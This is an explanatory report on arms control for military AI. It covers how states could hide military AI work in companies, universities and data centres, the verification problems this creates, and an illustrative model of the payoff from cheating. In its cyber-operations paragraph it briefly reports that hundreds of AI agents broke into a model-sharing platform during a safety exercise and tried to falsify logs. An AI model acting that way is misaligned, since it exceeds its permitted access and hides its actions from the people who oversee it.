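# Hiding military AI programmes in civilian research: the incentive to cheat on arms agreements

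## Military AI, dual use and the agreements states might break

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for tasks that otherwise require human perception or judgement, such as finding a vehicle in drone footage or picking out urgent items from intelligence reports. Governments have discussed limits on parts of it for more than a decade, mostly at the United Nations, and the presidents of the United States and China have taken up the subject since 2024. Any such limit would be hard to verify, because much of the work can go on inside companies, universities and commercial data centres, where an outsider would have trouble telling it from ordinary research. A government that meant to break a limit it had signed would have plenty of places to hide the work, so even governments that meant to comply would have good reason to worry about the others.

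### What military AI covers, and where it comes from

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, define military AI systems as those that a state's military institutions develop, operate or use. This definition depends on the institution, so the same image-recognition model counts as military when an air force uses it and as civilian when a company uses it to monitor crops.

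Targeting and surveillance are the most familiar military uses of AI. Armies use it to recognise objects in drone images, sift intelligence data and assess possible threats, as the Czech news site Centrum.cz notes in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Command-support software then helps officers decide how to respond to what the sensors have found. Fujimoto and Benz describe contractors' products that automatically assign tasks to drones and propose "kill chains", the sequences from spotting a target to striking it.

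Once a person has switched on an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike, so its operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that many military drones have a human pilot who makes these decisions from a distance, and that some autonomous weapons don't use AI.

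Cyber operations, which attack or defend computer networks, are the clearest example of how little can separate military from civilian AI. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 software agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise in 2026 and tried to falsify the logs. The models were commercial, but a military cyber unit would want much the same skills.

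AI is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian and military applications, and most of the inventing happens on the civilian side. Fujimoto and Benz discuss a point Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison made in 2023, that private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. A military AI system typically starts as a general model that a company trains for commercial reasons. A contractor then fine-tunes the model, training it further for a particular task, perhaps on images of armoured vehicles, and connects the result to a weapon or a command post. Only these later steps are distinctively military, and they can be a small part of the total effort. Kissinger and Allison also held that AI advances in small laboratories and computing clusters. That is truer of fine-tuning than of training the largest models, which requires data centres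 too big to overlook.

The overlap between civilian and military AI lets states hide military work behind civilian cover, meaning a real or pretended civilian purpose. It also limits what governments can sensibly ban. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concludes that a ban on all military applications of AI is probably infeasible, but that states might prohibit or regulate particular ones. Some scholars are more pessimistic, arguing that AI has low distinguishability (outsiders can't easily tell its military use from its civilian use) and high integration (a state's armed forces and economy use it widely).

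### Four things an agreement could limit

CNAS sorts arms control by the stage at which it applies: access to a technology, development and production, the quantity a state may hold, and use in war. For AI, it helps to sort rules slightly differently, by what exactly they would cover, because that determines what would count as a breach.

An agreement could ban a particular use of AI, such as ordering a nuclear launch. A government could then build and train any system it likes without breaking the agreement, as long as it doesn't put the system to the banned use. Even after a breach, proof may be hard to find because, as Anews observes, public information does not always show how far humans took part in a given attack.

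A rule about deployed systems would forbid armed forces from fielding a type of weapon, such as a drone that finds and attacks people on its own. A stricter rule might also forbid producing or stockpiling it. CNAS counts the ban on permanently blinding lasers among the successes of this approach, partly because the ban is narrow and still allows lasers that dazzle temporarily. With autonomous weapons, compliance with a narrow rule would often depend on software. The same drone could comply while a human chooses its targets, then violate the rule after an update lets it choose them itself.

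States could instead limit a capability, meaning what an AI system can do, whether or not any army has fielded it. An agreement might ban models that can break into defended military networks unaided, for example, and a state would breach it by training or keeping one. The parties would need an agreed test and access to the model to run it. They would also have to accept that a model good at finding flaws is useful to both defenders and attackers.

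The remaining option is to limit an input that developers need to build AI. The usual candidate is compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models. Analysts often count it in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the compute of a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. A state would break a compute limit if it held or used more than its allowance, or kept chips out of the count, regardless of what the chips were doing.

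US export controls already restrict an input to AI, but China never agreed to them. Washington licenses the sale of chips to China up to Nvidia's H200, and on 16 November 2026 it moved to restrict the computing power that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A smuggler who brings banned chips into China therefore breaks American law without putting the Chinese government in breach of an agreement.

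A limit on compute is easy to state, and CNAS finds that simple, clear limits last best, but it would restrict hospitals and search companies as well as armies. A limit on military use would not restrict civilians, but it would still let armies develop the technology.

### How one side checks on the other

Verification is the set of methods a party uses to gain justified confidence that another is keeping an agreement. Suppose two neighbouring countries promise to hold no more than 500 tanks each, and officers from each side visit the other's depots to count them. A depot that a country has reported and opened to agreed checks is a declared site, and one it has kept secret from its neighbour is an undeclared site. Each country can also use its own intelligence tools, such as satellites, without asking permission. These are called national technical means. CNAS points out that intelligence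 alone is sometimes enough to verify an agreement, but that weapons a state can develop in secret may call for a formal system of checks.

The detection problem is the difficulty of gathering enough information to notice a breach. A lorry factory might also assemble tank hulls indoors, and satellite photographs would show the same roof either way. A data centre is even harder to check, because even a visitor inside sees the same racks of chips whatever the software is for.

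The disclosure problem is the risk that inspection reveals military or commercial secrets the agreement does not cover. Officers who come to count tanks also see how thick the armour is and how many engines have been taken apart. CNAS says states resist verification partly because openness exposes their own weak points, even when they would like reassurance about a rival. A company that let foreign inspectors examine its models would also risk exposing its trade secrets.

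Breakout time is the time a state needs to turn permitted or hidden work into a usable military capability. If a treaty does not count tanks whose guns are in storage, and mechanics can refit the guns in a week, the breakout time is a week. Inspections every three months would then give little warning. For a limit on military AI, breakout time might be the time needed to turn a lawful civilian model into a tested system issued to soldiers.

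Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors distinguished two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, the SS-20, which a 1987 treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. The inspectors measured neutrons, which worked because the banned missile had a physical signature that experts on both sides could measure and accept. Fujimoto and Benz judge that AI has no equivalent yet, and add that research into the inner workings of models is not mature enough to give evidence everyone would accept.

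### What states have agreed to, as of December 2026

None of the main international commitments that bear on military AI limits its development as such.

| Commitment | Legally binding? | Verification? | Limits development of military AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International humanitarian law (the laws of war) | Yes | No inspections | No, though it forbids some weapons for their effects |
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy (2023) | No | None | No |
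| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons (November 2024) | No | None | No |
| US–China AI dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | No | None | No |
| Trump–Xi understanding on military decisions (November 2026) | No, and unwritten | None published | No |
| UN mandate on autonomous weapons (November 2026) | A mandate for talks; no rules yet | None yet | No |

Of these agreements, only humanitarian law is binding, and it applies to AI weapons as to any others. It governs how armed forces fight, requiring them to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. The 2023 declaration, which the United States launched and some fifty other governments joined, lists good practices such as testing and senior oversight.

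The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Many governments want a new protocol on autonomous weapons, but the treaty's review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, only gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference settled on the word "develop" in the mandate because some delegations would not accept "negotiate". The article also relays a Swiss broadcaster's account that the United States and Russia both opposed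 binding rules. In a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier, 163 states had called for negotiations. However, CNAS cites the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's view that a ban can hardly succeed without the states that make or use the weapon.

The US–China track grew out of President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry counts a session within the September trade talks as the first dialogue on AI. Later that month the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI) and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The channel would not limit either country's weapons. The announcement gave no starting date for it and did not specify which incidents would call for its use or what each side would have to disclose,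 according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report incidents.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The Straits Times carries two versions of this from the interview. In one, humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"; in the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A general who approved an offensive and then left each strike to software would satisfy the second rule but probably break the first. Centrum.cz raises the same doubt, and notes that China's account of the meeting mentions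 keeping AI under human control but names no military limit.

The point appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The two leaders did issue a joint declaration with President Putin in Shenzhen, but it covered strategic stability, oil supplies and UN reform. Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* reports that when NBC asked Trump what the minimal safeguards he and Xi had discussed would involve, he replied that they had not gone into definitions. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Press coverage up to the end of November seems to mention no separate formal session of the dialogue after September.

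### Secrecy and cheating

A state cheats when it has accepted a limit and breaches it while pretending to comply. Keeping military AI work secret is lawful under international law if no rule forbids the work or requires the state to report it.

A defence ministry might pay a university group, under a grant for traffic research, to train a model that tracks vehicles for missile crews. As of December 2026, this would be secrecy but not a breach of any international agreement on AI, because none bans the model or requires the ministry to declare it. It might still break the university's own rules. If the state later joined an agreement that capped such capabilities, or one that required it to declare all military training runs, the grant would become a breach on the day the agreement took effect. If the agreement limited only use, the grant would remain lawful, and the state would commit a breach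 when a missile crew let the model do something the agreement reserved for a human.

Most of what governments now hide in military AI is therefore probably not cheating, and evidence of hidden programmes does not by itself show that states break agreements. Today's lawful secrecy could still cause problems for a future agreement. A government that expects a limit in a few years can move its work under civilian cover now, at no legal risk, and sign later with a programme already in place that the other parties don't know to ask about.

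## How military AI work can be hidden in companies and universities

A government can use existing organisations as civilian cover for military AI work. Its researchers can fine-tune a general model that someone else trained. Its defence ministry can fund a university laboratory, buy from a commercial supplier or rent time in a data centre that also serves civilians. The government can also leave a civilian project alone for years and convert it to military use when the need arises.

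Military and civilian work often share people, tools and buildings openly, which this section calls mixing. Concealment means taking steps to keep outsiders from learning about the military work or who is doing it. The documented cases from the United States and China include both, and none is by itself a treaty breach.

### From crop survey to targeting aid

A company might sell crop surveys to an agriculture ministry. It starts with a general vision model that has learned to pick out shapes and textures from millions of satellite images. The company hires people to draw labelled boxes around wheat, maize and tractors in a few thousand images, then fine-tunes the model on them. Each week the finished model turns new satellite images into a map of what is growing where and how many machines are at work.

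If a missile brigade wants a tool that finds enemy launchers parked along forest tracks, the company can reuse the general model and most of its software.

| Step | Crop survey | Targeting aid | What an outsider would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Commercial satellite images of farmland | Commercial images of roads, woods and bases, perhaps with secret military ones | Little, unless the company orders images of odd places |
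| General training | The model learns shapes and textures | The same training run | Nothing, because the step is identical |
| Labels | Boxes around wheat, maize and tractors | Boxes around launchers, radars and armoured vehicles | Nothing from outside, but the labels are plain to anyone who reads them |
| Fine-tuning | A short run on a few chips | A short run on a few chips | Nothing without access to the data |
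| Testing | Comparison with farm visits and harvest records | Trials on real or dummy launchers, with military analysts | Possibly the launchers, or officers visiting the company |
| Customer | Agriculture ministry | Missile brigade | The buyer's name, unless a middleman signs the contract |
| Link to a weapon | None | The tool sends coordinates to command or fire-control software | A clear difference, but one that sits on a military network |

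Most of the military content is in the labels. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that AI systems are distinctive for the data they learn from, while their software and hardware are familiar. In the crop example, the data that would reveal the company's military work could fit on a memory stick.

People who label images for military AI may not know they are doing military work. In October 2017 Google sent images for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to find objects in drone footage, to CrowdFlower, a company that splits labelling work among thousands of online workers. A CrowdFlower account executive later told the American news site The Intercept (2019) that the workers did not know they were working for Google or the military, and that customers usually stayed anonymous. CrowdFlower also labelled images for driverless cars, so a request to mark vehicles would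 hardly have stood out.

Testing is harder to disguise. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that military models are brittle: one trained to recognise vehicles in forests may misidentify them in a desert, and its users may not notice. The missile brigade therefore needs to test its tool on missile launchers, including under camouflage nets and in snow, and farms have no launchers. A government could skip these tests, but would then be relying on a tool it had little reason to trust.

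Suppose labelling takes six weeks, fine-tuning two days and testing five months. Conversion then takes about six and a half months but uses the data centre for only two days, so someone who watched only the data centre would probably learn nothing. The company could shorten the suspicious part by choosing a civilian task close to the military one. Counting lorries for a transport ministry would be better cover than estimating wheat yields, because much of the labelling and testing would carry over.

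### Adapting a model that anyone can download

In a June 2024 paper, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence. Two of their three institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). To build ChatBIT, they took Llama 2 13B, a language model that the American company Meta had released for anyone to download, and fine-tuned it to answer questions on military subjects. Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), which carries the Reuters report that drew attention to the paper, notes that Meta's terms prohibited military use. Meta called the PLA's use unauthorised but had little means of enforcing its terms once the model was public.

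The researchers broke Meta's terms but described the work in an open paper under their own names, which is how Reuters could report it. ChatBIT is therefore a case of mixing. If they had not published, an outsider would have had very little to find, because a model of that size runs on a single server and anyone who has downloaded it can fine-tune it without contacting Meta again.

It is unclear how good ChatBIT was. The researchers claimed that it beat some models roughly 90 per cent as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but did not say how they measured this or whether anyone had put the tool into service. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that 100,000 military dialogue records could achieve much when most models are trained on trillions of tokens, or fragments of text. Her comparison is a little unfair, because the trillions are for a model's original training,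 which Meta had already paid for, and fine-tuning needs far less data. The tool may well have been mediocre, but it shows how small the military share of the work can be.

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, so the team took less than a year to download the model, build a prototype and publish the paper. This is a rough upper limit on the time needed to build a prototype, but it does not show how long the PLA would need to test one and issue it to its officers.

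Dawn also describes a paper in which two researchers at a Chinese state aircraft maker used Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming enemy electronics from the air. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, by a Harvard study group, reports that researchers at Xi'an Technological University used a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to generate military simulations. US companies have cooperated openly with their government. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that Meta changed its policy in November 2024 to let US government agencies use its models.

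Khlaaf and colleagues also argue that commercial models often learn from personal information about civilians, which is useful for surveillance and for drawing up target lists. If they are right, ordinary models already have some military capability before anyone fine-tunes them, which would leave even less to detect. But they also hold that models built narrowly for a military purpose do better at their task, so an army would still have a reason to adapt the models it downloaded.

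### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in April 2017 and spoke about it openly, but the Pentagon and Google kept quiet about Google's part in it for about six months.

Google's contract ran through ECS Federal, which The Intercept (2018) describes as a technology staffing company in Northern Virginia. *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (The Intercept, 2018) quotes emails in which Aileen Black, who worked on Google's defence sales, explained the arrangement to colleagues in September 2017. She wrote that the terms ruled out press releases without mutual consent and that the Defense Department would say nothing about Google without the company's approval. She expected Google to receive $15 million over 18 months and the programme's budget to grow to $250 million a year. The head of Google's cloud business later told staff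 that the contract was worth only $9 million.

An outsider would have seen a little-known contractor working for the Pentagon, and Google engineers using TensorFlow, machine-learning tools that Google had made free for everyone. Google's own employees eventually exposed the work. News of it spread on an internal mailing list, and *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (Conger and Cameron) broke the story in March 2018. *Defense Department Is Using Google's AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance* (Vanian, 2018) reported that Google confirmed its involvement the same day. The company said that the software flagged images in unclassified data for people to review, and was for "non-offensive uses only".

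Google concealed this work from journalists and its own staff rather than from foreign inspectors. Exposure did the Pentagon limited harm. Thousands of employees signed a petition, about a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract expire in March 2019. But The Intercept (2019) reported that Google's internal ethics review had approved another company to carry on the work. The data-analysis firm Palantir has since taken over the programme. The Pentagon refused to release any of its 5,000 pages on Google's role, saying they contained security information about critical infrastructure (The Intercept, 2019).

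Such leaks may be rarer now. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google later shut down many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026). Engineers would be even less likely to leak in a country that imprisons people for talking to reporters.

The newest American contracts are public, so they show military and civilian work being mixed in the same companies, not military work being hidden. By May 2026 Google, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to let the US military use their technology in classified systems for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told the armed forces and their contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

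Outsiders can know that these contracts exist without knowing what the military does with the models, and even the developers may not know. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that Google can't veto particular uses and has committed to changing its safety filters when the government asks. Once a general model is on a classified network, an officer could switch from summarising reports to ranking targets by typing a different request, with no conversion period. But another DeepMind researcher told Nolan that models like Google's Gemini are still too slow and too large to run inside a weapon such as a drone, so an army would need a smaller, specialised model.

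### China's suppliers and university laboratories

China's government has a policy of combining military and civilian work, called military-civil fusion, which aims to give the PLA access to civilian technology and to make private firms compete for defence orders. President Hu Jintao introduced it in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it central to defence policy. An earlier policy, from 1978, had instead encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods. Chinese officials have used the term "military-civil fusion" less often in public in recent years, for unclear reasons, but their goals seem unchanged. The Belfer Center's study group adds that Chinese law compels companies to cooperate with state security bodies on request.

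The most detailed open evidence on who supplies the PLA with AI is in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The study collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, and examined the 338 organisations that had won at least two. Of these, 243 were companies that report no state ownership, two-thirds of which were founded after 2010. Together, the 243 companies won 764 contracts.

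PIESAT, a remote-sensing company listed on the Shanghai stock exchange, is a real business similar to the invented crop surveyor. Its products include satellite data software, automatic target recognition and simulated combat. Its PLA contracts included one for $572,622 for a data-analysis and AI system, and another for software to display data about the marine environment. A fisheries agency could just as easily have ordered the marine software, so only the buyer's name marks that contract as military.

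Chinese universities, including some with no prominent military links, also win such contracts. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won fifteen and Tsinghua University seven. One of Shanghai Jiao Tong's was for research on a "Bidirectional Control Method for Neural Network Decision-Making Module", a title that would fit in at a civilian conference. East China Normal University won five, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings.

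A foreign analyst could use laboratories' known military ties to decide which ones to watch. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, rates Chinese universities by the risk from such ties. McFaul and colleagues checked its list against the 51 universities in their data that had won at least two contracts. The list rated 14 of them medium or low risk and left out eight, so an analyst who watched only the high-risk universities would have missed 22 of the 51.

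Other signs of a defence project are its funding source and a change in what the laboratory will discuss. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a scenario in which a university AI laboratory starts to work under military secrecy rules and its researchers publish less. This secrecy could attract attention, so a careful sponsor might let them keep publishing the general method and withhold only the military data. Timing is harder to judge, because the awards that McFaul and colleagues counted do not show when, or whether, a laboratory's prototype reaches soldiers.

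The PLA announced all of these contracts itself, so they are examples of mixing. It also publishes requests for proposals. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul reviewed thousands of them from the same two years and found demand for decision-support systems, sensor enhancement and data fusion. The Decoder's summary of their work also lists ship tracking and target acquisition. Neither set of documents includes secret contracts, so the evidence can't show how much the PLA conceals. A government that planned to break a limit it had signed could also stop publishing the notices that would reveal the breach.

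Sources disagree about how well military-civil fusion works. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) presents China's growth in AI as a state-directed campaign with the PLA as a central beneficiary. Strider sells intelligence about such risks and SCSP works to strengthen American competitiveness, so both have some interest in portraying China as a threat. The South China Morning Post's *Why red tape is a bigger challenge than US* is more sceptical. It says that for decades private bidding for defence orders was mostly talk, and that private firms are now becoming a real force but still contend with red tape, corruption and American sanctions.

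The procurement data partly supports each side. Private companies won about 61 per cent of the contracts they bid for, close to the 63 per cent for state-owned ones, which suggests real competition. However, each notice lists only the three most competitive bidders, so the true rates could differ. State-owned firms and research institutions with defence ties still made up eleven of the top fifteen suppliers. The average contract for a state-owned firm was worth about $747,000, against $170,000 for a private one. McFaul and colleagues conclude that fusion may be yielding results, but they cannot tell whether the policy caused the growth in private suppliers.

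The more cautious reading seems to fit this evidence better. The PLA can buy AI from civilian firms, but many of the purchases are small, and state-owned companies are still protected from competition for major weapons. A government considering civilian cover therefore can't assume that having many civilian suppliers will get their work to the army quickly or in a usable form.

### Data centres that serve both

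A data centre looks the same whatever its chips are running, so an outsider would need the booking records or the data on the machines to identify a military user. The operator can keep both private.

The Chengdu Intelligent Computing Center, which opened in 2022, is one of the largest AI computing sites in southwest China. Strider and SCSP describe it as a general-purpose centre that also advertises "smart military" services to the PLA, including developing drones and analysing visual data for combat. Since the centre promotes these services itself, it is another example of mixing civilian and military work.

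Strider and SCSP also looked at 856 owners, operators, technology suppliers and parent companies behind China's AI data centres and found that 88, about one in ten, had ties to the military, the defence industry or organisations under American restrictions. Such a tie might only mean that a company is registered as a PLA supplier. It doesn't show that anyone does military work at the company's data centres, and an army could rent computing time from a company with no known ties.

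Switching a shared data centre to military work could take as little as a few hours if the operator has free capacity and the data is not secret. Secret data makes the switch slower. In 2017 Google, unlike Amazon and Microsoft, had no cloud service for secret government data, and its Maven work used unclassified images while the Pentagon sped up Google's security certification. Separate, certified machines would protect an army's secrets but make its presence easier to spot. If the army used ordinary shared machines, it would have to trust the operator's staff. To hide an entire data centre, the government would also have to hide its chips and electricity supply.

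### Civilian work that a state converts later

A government can also wait until a civilian laboratory has built a good satellite-image model, and only then put it to military use. If the laboratory has no military customer before then, an inspector who declares it civilian would be correct. TensorFlow is a modest example, since Google had released it for general use before Maven applied it to drone footage.

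Simmons-Edler and colleagues list AI-enabled weapons and command systems from nine countries, and say that many rely on models and tools from civilian research. The list includes the Lancet, a Russian drone that crashes into its target, developed by the drone maker ZALA Aero, and Lavender, a targeting system developed by Israel's armed forces. Neither entry suggests that the work was hidden in civilian research. If civilian research did contribute to these systems, that alone would show only that civilian and military work were mixed, not that the military work was concealed.

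The signs of conversion appear late, when the government orders military labels, brings in analysts to test the model and connects it to a command system. How much warning they give depends on the breakout time, and the best-documented estimate of that comes from Maven. The Pentagon wanted the programme running within six months of founding it. Conger and Cameron relay reports that American forces were using it against Islamic State by December 2017, eight months after it began. Google's part moved more slowly. It had a contract by September 2017, but the Air Force analysts who would use its software were not due to start testing it until June 2018.

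Maven had a generous budget and could recruit partners in public. A secret programme would probably lack both advantages and take longer as a result. But Maven began when "nobody in the department had a clue" how to buy and field AI properly, according to the defence analyst Greg Allen. Armed forces have had years of practice since then and can start from far better models. Eight months is therefore only a rough guide to how long a first image-recognition tool might take, and a government that had prepared its labels and test sites in advance would probably need less time.

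## How civilian cover changes the payoff from cheating

A state that secretly breaks an agreement limiting what its military AI may do gains if the breach stays hidden until the new system is ready, and loses if the other parties find it first. Civilian cover makes early discovery less likely, so it can make cheating worthwhile when it otherwise would not be. Cover also has drawbacks for the cheating state, which are easier to overlook.

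### The basic calculation

A state that cheats gains G if its programme produces results before the other parties catch it, and loses L if they catch it first. G might be the value of targeting software that gives the army an edge for a few years before its rival catches up. L covers the wasted work, any sanctions, and the lost benefits of the agreement, which the other parties will probably abandon. If P is the total chance that they catch the state first, the expected payoff from cheating, measured relative to complying, is (1 − P)G − PL. This is positive when P is below G/(G + L).

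If G = 60 and L = 140, the break-even point is 60/200, or 0.30, so the state cheats if it thinks its chance of getting caught is lower than that. The numbers in this model are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

Each year, the other parties have a probability q of finding the programme. If the work takes T years, the programme stays hidden throughout with probability (1 − q)ᵀ, so P = 1 − (1 − q)ᵀ. Suppose the ministry spends three years building its system in a military laboratory that foreign intelligence agencies already watch, and q is 0.30. P is then 0.66, and cheating loses about 71. Now suppose the ministry does the same work inside a crop-survey company, under the same agreement and penalties, and q drops to 0.08. P is then 0.22, and cheating gains about 16.

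To deter the state again, the other parties would have to raise q to about 0.11, which would still let most hidden programmes finish. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models secret advances in AI under an agreement, reaches a similar result with different payoffs. In its example, a finding has to come within 12 months to be in time, and a 32 per cent chance of that is enough to make a secret advance worth no more than cooperation. Checks that take 31 months, on average, to find anything would provide that chance.

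However, a state that cheats anyway under those checks succeeds 68 per cent of the time. By the paper's formula, holding its success rate to 10 per cent would take about six times as many findings per month. Deterring a government that does this calculation therefore takes far fewer findings than stopping one that has misjudged the odds or doesn't mind the penalty.

### Weaker evidence, faster work and someone else's money

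Cover also makes the evidence ambiguous. If analysts learn that missile officers keep visiting the crop-survey company, the government can say the officers were buying maps. Allies who would have joined sanctions after a clear breach may ask for more proof, so the state can expect a smaller penalty. If L falls by half, to 70, the gain from cheating under cover rises from 16 to about 31, and the break-even point rises from 0.30 to 0.46. The other parties would then need a yearly detection chance of about 0.19 to deter the state.

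The length of the breach matters just as much. The crop surveyor's ordinary work is lawful, so the breach begins only when the company starts converting that work to military use. If the conversion takes one year instead of three, a state breaks even at q = 0.30, the rate that made the three-year military programme such a bad idea. If it takes eight months, as Project Maven reportedly did, the state gains about 18 at the same q.

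| Case | Yearly chance of detection (q) | Years (T) | Loss if caught (L) | Total chance of detection (P) | Break-even P | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military laboratory | 0.30 | 3 | 140 | 0.66 | 0.30 | −71 |
| Military laboratory, fast conversion | 0.30 | 1 | 140 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Civilian cover | 0.08 | 3 | 140 | 0.22 | 0.30 | +16 |
| Civilian cover, ambiguous evidence | 0.08 | 3 | 70 | 0.22 | 0.46 | +31 |
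| Civilian cover, ambiguous evidence, fast conversion | 0.08 | 1 | 70 | 0.08 | 0.46 | +50 |

*G = 60 throughout. All figures are illustrative.*

One response to fast conversion is faster checking. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that the stability of an AI agreement depends largely on how big a lead the first state to defect can build. If verification worked almost in real time, a defector might have only hours to do something decisive, which would reduce G as well as raise P. But *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that checks can help deterrence and still burden the parties so heavily that they won't sign. When civilian cover shortens the time available for checks, deterrence may require more checking than the parties will accept.

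The calculation so far also ignores the cost of the programme. Suppose it costs 20. The gain of 16 from cheating under civilian cover then becomes a loss of about 4, and cheating is no longer worthwhile for the ministry. But if sales of crop maps pay for 12 of the 20, cheating gains the ministry about 8. This income probably matters most to governments with tight budgets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states may see such large benefits in a violation that they would spend billions of dollars getting round the checks, and a government willing to spend that much wouldn't need the income from map sales.

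### What an alarm is worth

Suppose 1,000 laboratories could be doing work that an agreement bans, and 100 of them are. An intelligence agency's checks raise an alarm at 60 of the 100 guilty laboratories and at 45 (5 per cent) of the 900 innocent ones. A laboratory that sets off an alarm therefore has a 57 per cent chance (60 in 105) of being guilty.

Now suppose civilian and military work look so alike that the checks wrongly flag 30 per cent of innocent laboratories. They still catch 60 of the guilty ones, but they also flag 270 innocent ones, so a flagged laboratory has only an 18 per cent chance of being guilty. If the other parties will act only on accusations that are more likely true than false, they will now act on none of these alarms, whereas before they acted on all of them.

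*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) distinguishes the chance of a false alarm, when the inspected party is behaving legally, from the chance of a missed violation, when it isn't. An agency can usually reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence, but it then misses more violations. If a stricter standard brought the false-alarm rate back down to 5 per cent and the detection rate down to 20 per cent, an alarm would mean about a 31 per cent chance of guilt, and four out of five violators would go undetected.

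The agency could also wait for several alarms about the same laboratory. If the false alarm rate were 5 per cent, two independent alarms would make guilt about 94 per cent likely. At 30 per cent, it would take four to exceed the 57 per cent likelihood that a single alarm gives at the 5 per cent rate. The alarms would probably not be independent, however. A company that really sells maps to the army would have visits from officers, payments from a defence ministry in its accounts and military addresses in its email, all for the same innocent reason.

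This is an old problem with dual-use technology. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, observes that a state's new transport links alarm its neighbours more if they have no commercial value, because their only purpose could then be military. A railway to an empty frontier was fairly good evidence of a plan to send troops there, but a railway busy with grain wagons proved very little. Most military AI under civilian cover would also have a plausible civilian use, so seeing the work would prove little about its military purpose.

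Accusers also have trouble showing their evidence. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* points out that a government that reveals how it discovered a breach may teach the violator how to hide the next one, so accusations based on secret intelligence often amount to "just trust us". Commercial satellite images avoid this problem for things visible from above, but they would help much less with a change in what a laboratory's software recognises. The article also argues that when states get better at hiding violations, an agreement needs more intrusive checks, which expose more secrets, a trade-off that Coe and Vaynman have modelled.

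False alarms also hurt states that comply. The model gives these states a payoff of zero, but one that expects repeated accusations and perhaps sanctions would get less than that, so it would have less to lose by cheating.

### When the inspector can choose where to look

Inspectors decide when and where to look, and a cheat tries to guess what they will do. A fixed yearly chance of detection leaves out this interaction. Game theorists have studied it since the 1960s with inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources faces an "inspectee" who may want to break a rule. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal as an inspection scheme that makes legal behaviour the inspectee's best choice.

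*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes an early inspection game by Melvin Dresher. The inspector has a fixed number of visits to spread over a larger number of periods, and the inspectee can count the visits and violate the rule in at most one period. If the visits followed a regular timetable, the inspectee would violate in a gap, so the inspector has to make them unpredictable. The inspector must also worry about running out of visits, since after the last one the inspectee can violate without being caught. Michael Maschler later showed that if the inspector can commit in advance to the right random schedule, the inspectee behaves legally for as long as any visits remain.

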